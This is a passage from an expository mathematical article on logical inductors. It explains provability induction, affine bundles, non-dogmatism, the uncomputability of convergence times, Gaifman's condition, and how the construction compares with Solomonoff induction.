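By Theorem 4.4.2, if an efficiently computable sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to p.

A list of theorems counts as pseudorandom, even though it is like a coin that always lands heads, because the definition only requires every permitted selection to have the same frequency of truths. If every sentence is a theorem, $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ is always 1, so the fraction above equals 1 for any weights. The sequence is therefore pseudorandom with frequency 1, and its prices on the diagonal tend to 1.

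The general proof uses the same trader with p in place of 1. For the digits of π, with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the trader never pays more than 9 cents a share. A thousand shares cost it at most $90, and about a hundred of them should pay a dollar each. This estimate follows from the assumption of pseudorandomness, because the trader's purchases form a permitted weighting and the fraction of its shares that pay off must therefore tend to p. Since that fraction only approaches p, Garrabrant and colleagues allow for a shortfall of ε/4. Their inequality therefore has ε/4 where the one above has ε/2, and it holds only from some day onwards. Theorems need no such allowance because every share pays off eventually.

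### Sentences that can be disproved

For a sequence $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ of disprovable sentences, the trader sells instead of buying. It places a full order when the price of $\psi_n$ is at least ε, and the order shrinks to nothing as the price falls to ε/2. A trader that sells a share for 15 cents receives the money immediately but owes a dollar in any world where $\psi_n$ is true. Its worst-case worth is −$0.85 until the refutation arrives and +$0.15 afterwards, the same as if it had bought a theorem at 85 cents. The same inequality follows, with the number of shares sold in place of $B_n$.

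The first half of the theorem can't replace this argument by itself. Applying it to the negations, which are all provable, shows that the price of "not $\psi_n$" tends to 1. This doesn't force the price of $\psi_n$ toward 0, because a market can be incoherent on any particular day, so both sentences can have high prices.

### Linear relations between sentences

A trader can also profit from a bundle of shares whose total value is predictable even when the value of each share is not. Affine Provability Induction (4.5.4) generalises the theorem to such bundles. A bundle for day n has the form

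$$A_n = c + \alpha_1 \varphi_{n,1} + \dots + \alpha_k \varphi_{n,k},$$

where c is an amount of cash and each α is a number of shares, negative for shares sold. The number of sentences k can change from day to day, and the coefficients may depend continuously on the market's prices. An efficient program must be able to write the bundles out, and the absolute values of the coefficients, including c, must add up to no more than some fixed bound. If $A_n$ is worth at least b in every world consistent with Γ, for every n, then

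$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(A_n) \ge b ,$$

so for any margin, the bundle's price on day n is below b by more than that margin for only finitely many n. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". If the bundle is always worth exactly b, its price tends to b. Provability induction is the case in which $A_n$ is a single share of $\varphi_n$ and b is 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the affine theorem in two steps, each with its own trader. They first show that the limiting price of each bundle is at least b. If it weren't, a trader could wait until the price had almost stopped moving and the deductive process had shown what the bundle was worth, and then buy it every day at an immediate profit. They then show that the price on day n can't be too low infinitely often. If it were, another trader could buy the bundle on day n and, because the limiting prices are right,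 sell it after its price rose, without waiting for a proof. This trader would end up with no shares, so its profit would be the same in every world.

This trader needs a budget too, because it may hold many bundles at once that have not yet recovered. A lemma in the paper's appendix handles the budgeting for all such strategies. Roughly, no efficient strategy can trade against a logical inductor and repeatedly make a guaranteed profit of at least some fixed fraction of the number of shares traded.

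The affine theorem implies that the prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" add up to nearly 1 on day n for large n, since a bundle with one share of each is worth exactly a dollar in every world consistent with Γ. If the prices are 30, 25 and 35 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and gain 10 cents once the deductive process has proved that exactly one of the sentences is true. If each costs 50 cents, the trader can sell one share of each for $1.50 and owe only a dollar. The trader doesn't need to know which output is correct in either case.

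Implications work in a similar way. Suppose a second program, helper, outputs "err" on an input n only when prg(n) is 0. A bundle with one share of "prg(n) = 0" bought and one share of "helper(n) = err" sold is never worth less than zero, so for large n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" on day n is at least about as high as the price of "helper(n) = err". Garrabrant and colleagues also describe groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true but it is hard to tell which three. For large n, the seven prices on day n add up to about 3, though evidence about individual sentences can still move each price up or down.

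## How late can belief come, and what does the theorem not guarantee?

Provability induction guarantees that for every ε there is a day N after which the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n stays above 1 − ε. Neither the theorem nor Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of "timely manner" limits how large N can be. The researchers warn that convergence may take a very long time.

### Spoiling a logical inductor for any number of days

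By Closure under Finite Perturbations (Theorem 4.6.1), if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor is therefore still a logical inductor if every price on its first trillion days is changed to 0. So for any sequence of theorems and any day, some logical inductor prices every theorem in the sequence at 0 until that day. Likewise, even if a single theorem is proved on day 100, some logical inductor still gives it probability 0 on day 1,000,000.

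The reason is easiest to see when each price list has only finitely many nonzero prices, as LIA's lists do. If a trader exploits the spoiled market, we can build a new trader with the spoiled price lists written into its program. It does nothing on the spoiled days and copies the old trader's orders on all the others. Skipping finitely many days of trading, even a trillion, changes a trader's worth by at most a fixed sum. Exploitation requires unlimited gains, so the new trader exploits the original market.

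### Why no program can compute the day

For any theory that can represent computable functions, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute when a given logical inductor's prices become reliable (Proposition 5.5.1). Such an algorithm would take any sentence φ and any ε and return a day. If φ is provable, its price would have to stay above 1 − ε on every day after that one. If φ is not provable, the algorithm could return any day.

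The proof uses the Non-Dogmatism theorem (4.6.2), which says that if Γ does not prove φ, the limiting price of φ is below 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, it is above 0. For the first half, suppose the price of an unprovable φ tended to 1. A trader could sell one share when the price passed 1/2, another when it passed 3/4, another at 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third, and so on, for a total of no more than a dollar. Since Γ doesn't prove φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is false, and there the trader keeps at least 50 cents for every share it has sold. Its possible gains are unlimited, so it exploits the market.

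Now suppose f were computable. To find out whether Γ proves a given φ, run two searches side by side:

- Look through all possible proofs for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
- Compute the inductor's prices and look for a whole number b and a day n such that n > f(φ, 1/b) and $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) \le 1 - 1/b$. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search through prices finds nothing because f is correct for φ. If φ is not provable, the search for a proof finds nothing, but φ's limiting price is below 1. So for some b the price is below 1 − 1/b on all late enough days, and the search through prices succeeds. The procedure therefore always stops with the right answer, but no algorithm can decide provability in such a theory, so f cannot be computable.

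The same is true of the day N in provability induction. The constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, and for this sequence N is a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. A program that returned a day for every efficiently computable sequence, and was correct whenever all the members were theorems, would therefore compute f. For any one sequence, N is a fixed number, so some program prints it, but there is no general method for finding N.

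Mercier and colleagues consider this kind of ignorance fatal in a related case, that of probabilities a program can only approach in the limit. No one knows at any finite stage how close the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They argue that such a probability is as useless to finite beings as one that no formula can define. They reject the defence that statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, because statisticians usually know how fast their estimates converge. The same objection can be made to a logical inductor's limiting prices. Provability induction does constrain prices on finite days, since it allows only finitely many errors of a given size on the diagonal, but it gives no rate of convergence.

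### Later proofs mean slower belief

The length of the proofs doesn't appear in the theorem, but it can limit how fast the prices rise. For example, suppose a toy theory's axioms are unrelated basic sentences $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and the deductive process outputs $a_n$ on day $2^n$. By provability induction, the price of $a_n$ on day $n$ tends to 1. Let $\delta_n$ be 1 minus this price.

Suppose a trader sells one share of $a_n$ on every day n, whatever the price. In the world where all the sentences are true, it loses the shortfall $\delta_n$ on each share. By day 1,000, the process has output only nine of the sentences, so the other 991 are false in some plausible world. The trader's possible gains therefore grow without limit. If the $\delta_n$ added up to a finite sum, its possible losses would be bounded and it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the $\delta_n$ must therefore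 add up to infinity, which rules out a shortfall that shrinks like 1/n², for example.

A more selective trader gives a much stronger limit. It sells one share when the price passes 1/2, another at 3/4, another at 7/8 and so on, like the trader in the proof of Non-Dogmatism, but it watches the price of $a_n$ on day n, a new sentence each day. It can lose at most a dollar in total. The number of unproved sentences among those it has sold can therefore never exceed some fixed number K, because otherwise its possible gains would be unlimited. A sentence sold on day n or later stays unproved until at least day $2^n$. So between day n and day $2^n$, the price can pass at most K new levels.

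Suppose K is 3 and the price has not yet passed 1/2 when day 10 begins. It can pass only 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 before day 1,024, so the shortfall is at least 1/16 until then. By the same reasoning, the shortfall is at least 1/128 until day $2^{1024}$. Smoothing the trader's orders to make them continuous changes K slightly but not the argument. If the process took longer to output the sentences, the price would have to rise more slowly. The argument also applies to Peano arithmetic for any sequence whose unproved members can all be false together in a plausible world.

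### What can be bounded for LIA

For LIA, we can at least bound how much a trader buys at prices that are too low. The composite trader against which LIA sets its prices contains a copy of each efficient trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and the copy of the kth trader with budget b has weight $2^{-k-b}$. Suppose the kth trader is the one used to prove provability induction for some sequence and some ε. It is never down more than $1, so a budget of $2 never restricts it.

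Lemmas in Garrabrant and colleagues limit its winnings. The composite is never up by as much as a dollar in any plausible world. The other traders in the composite can't lose more than $2 between them, because their budgets multiplied by their weights add up to at most 2. Our trader's worth multiplied by its weight is therefore below $3, which makes its own worth less than $3 \cdot 2^{k+2}$ dollars. The trader also makes at least ε/2 on every share, apart from the dollar it may have at risk. If it has bought B shares since joining the composite on day k, then

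$$-1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} B \;<\; 3 \cdot 2^{k+2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \;<\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(3 \cdot 2^{k+2} + 1\right).$$

For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the trader's weight is 1/4,096, its worth stays below $12,288, and it buys fewer than 245,780 shares.

Place 10 is a generous assumption. If the list puts shorter programs first, a trader with a 100-bit program could be at about place $10^{30}$, and k appears in the exponent.

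The bound also limits the number of shares the trader buys, not the number of days on which prices are too low. The trader holds at most one unsettled share at a time, and while it waits for a proof, the prices can be too low every day without adding to B. If the proof of $\varphi_n$ arrives on day $2^n$, each wait is vastly longer than the one before. A limit of 245,780 shares allows hundreds of thousands of such waits, so it gives no useful bound on the date of the last error.

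### Every instance, but not the general claim

Provability induction covers the sentences "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" one at a time. Γ doesn't prove the general sentence "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2", so by Non-Dogmatism the probability a logical inductor assigns to that sentence converges to a limit below 1. Γ also doesn't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor comes to believe, for each n in turn, that Γ yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols, but it never approaches certainty that Γ yields no contradiction at all.

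The simpler an unprovable sentence is, the further below 1 its price must settle. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. By the Occam Bounds theorem (4.6.4), there is a constant c > 0 such that the limiting price of any unprovable φ is at most $1 - c\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, and the limiting price of any φ that Γ does not refute is at least $c\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$. Unless φ is very simple, these bounds allow almost any price between 0 and 1, so the general claim about prg could settle at 99% or at 1%.

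This behaviour makes sense because the limiting prices are a weighted mixture of all the worlds consistent with Γ. If Γ doesn't prove the general claim, some of these worlds make it false while making every instance true. They contain extra "nonstandard" numbers that come after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the claim fails for one of these. Non-Dogmatism ensures that such worlds keep some of the weight.

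Haim Gaifman proposed a stricter standard in 1964, under which a reasoner's belief in a true generalisation should approach certainty as she sees more and more of its instances. Logical inductors do not meet this standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable procedure can both meet it and be coherent in the limit.

Mercier and colleagues help to explain the conflict by proving that a general form of Gaifman's condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The condition requires the probability of "some number has property ψ" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property ψ" as n grows. Peano arithmetic settles all simple calculations, so their probabilities are already 0 or 1. If some number has ψ, the finite claims eventually get probability 1, and if no number does, they all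 get 0. The general claim gets the same probability as the finite claims in the limit. Repeating this step for sentences with more quantifiers ("for every", "there is") extends the result to all of arithmetic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. A formula can define anything that a program can approach in the limit, so no program can approach these probabilities.

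Weakening coherence doesn't help much. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's demand, are non-dogmatic and meet even a very weak form of coherence. Their work also showed that there is no computable approximation to a probability distribution proposed by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which has many attractive properties, including Gaifman's. A better algorithm therefore can't simply add certainty about true generalisations to what logical inductors already do. If "Γ is consistent" is added to the axioms, its probability will tend to 1, but the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either.

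### Markets that already know the answers

The logical induction criterion concerns one deductive process at a time, so a market can satisfy it without learning anything from the theorems it receives. Suppose someone who knows a deductive process's program builds a market that runs LIA on a private copy of that process. This market is a logical inductor over the process, but it would set the same prices if the real theorems never arrived, because its prices reflect what its designer knew in advance. If it were connected to another process that refutes the sentences the first affirms, it would keep pricing those sentences near 1, and a trader could make unlimited money selling them.

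A more demanding property is for one procedure to satisfy the criterion for every deductive process. LIA has this property because its construction works for any deductive process. On day n it uses only the theorems output by that day, so its prices that day are the same for any two processes that differ only afterwards. LIA therefore can't be relying on later theorems when it gives $\varphi_n$ a high price long before the proof arrives.

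A market can fail to be a logical inductor by being certain too far ahead of the proofs, even if it is right. In the toy theory above, a market could correctly price every $a_n$ at exactly $1 from the first day. But a trader that sold one share a day would lose nothing in any world, and in some plausible worlds it would gain almost a dollar a day. The criterion counts these gains because it uses the worlds that are still plausible at the time, so the market fails it.

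### An ideal standard for reasoning

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm, LIA, as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". LIA finds each day's prices by brute force, testing every candidate price list against every assignment of true or false to the sentences that the composite trades. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days it needs to converge, and they leave open how to measure it. No one can direct LIA to concentrate on a question of interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

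These limits matter in Levine's example of programs that read each other's source code. If a fast program lists opponents that all provably cooperate, the price of "opponent n cooperates" on day n tends to 1. This gives no assurance to a program that has to deal with one particular opponent today. For programs that cooperate only after finding a proof that the other will, Levine asks how to calculate the length of proof they must be prepared to search for. Proposition 5.5.1 rules out a comparable general formula for the day when a logical inductor's prices become reliable.

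Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which they also regard as an ideal and not a tool. Solomonoff's predictor uses every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, weights simpler ones more heavily, and updates by Bayes' rule. No program can run it, but the idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will inspire practical methods in the same way.

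Solomonoff's predictor does have a bound on its errors. Suppose the shortest program that produces a sequence of bits is k bits long. At each step, the predictor's probability for the correct next bit falls short of 1 by some amount, and over all time these shortfalls add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit program, this is about 69 plus the constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) studies a case closer to provability induction, where only some of the bits follow a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it while the rest are arbitrary. According to an earlier theorem, the predictor becomes nearly certain of the bits that follow the rule, but that theorem relied on an unpublished proof and gave no rate. The 2026 paper proves upper bounds on the rate.

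Solomonoff's predictor sees each bit right after predicting it, but a logical inductor may have to wait until day $2^n$ or later to learn whether it was right about the $n$th sentence. In the toy theory the shortfalls add up to infinity, so no bound like $k \ln 2$ can hold for logical inductors in general.
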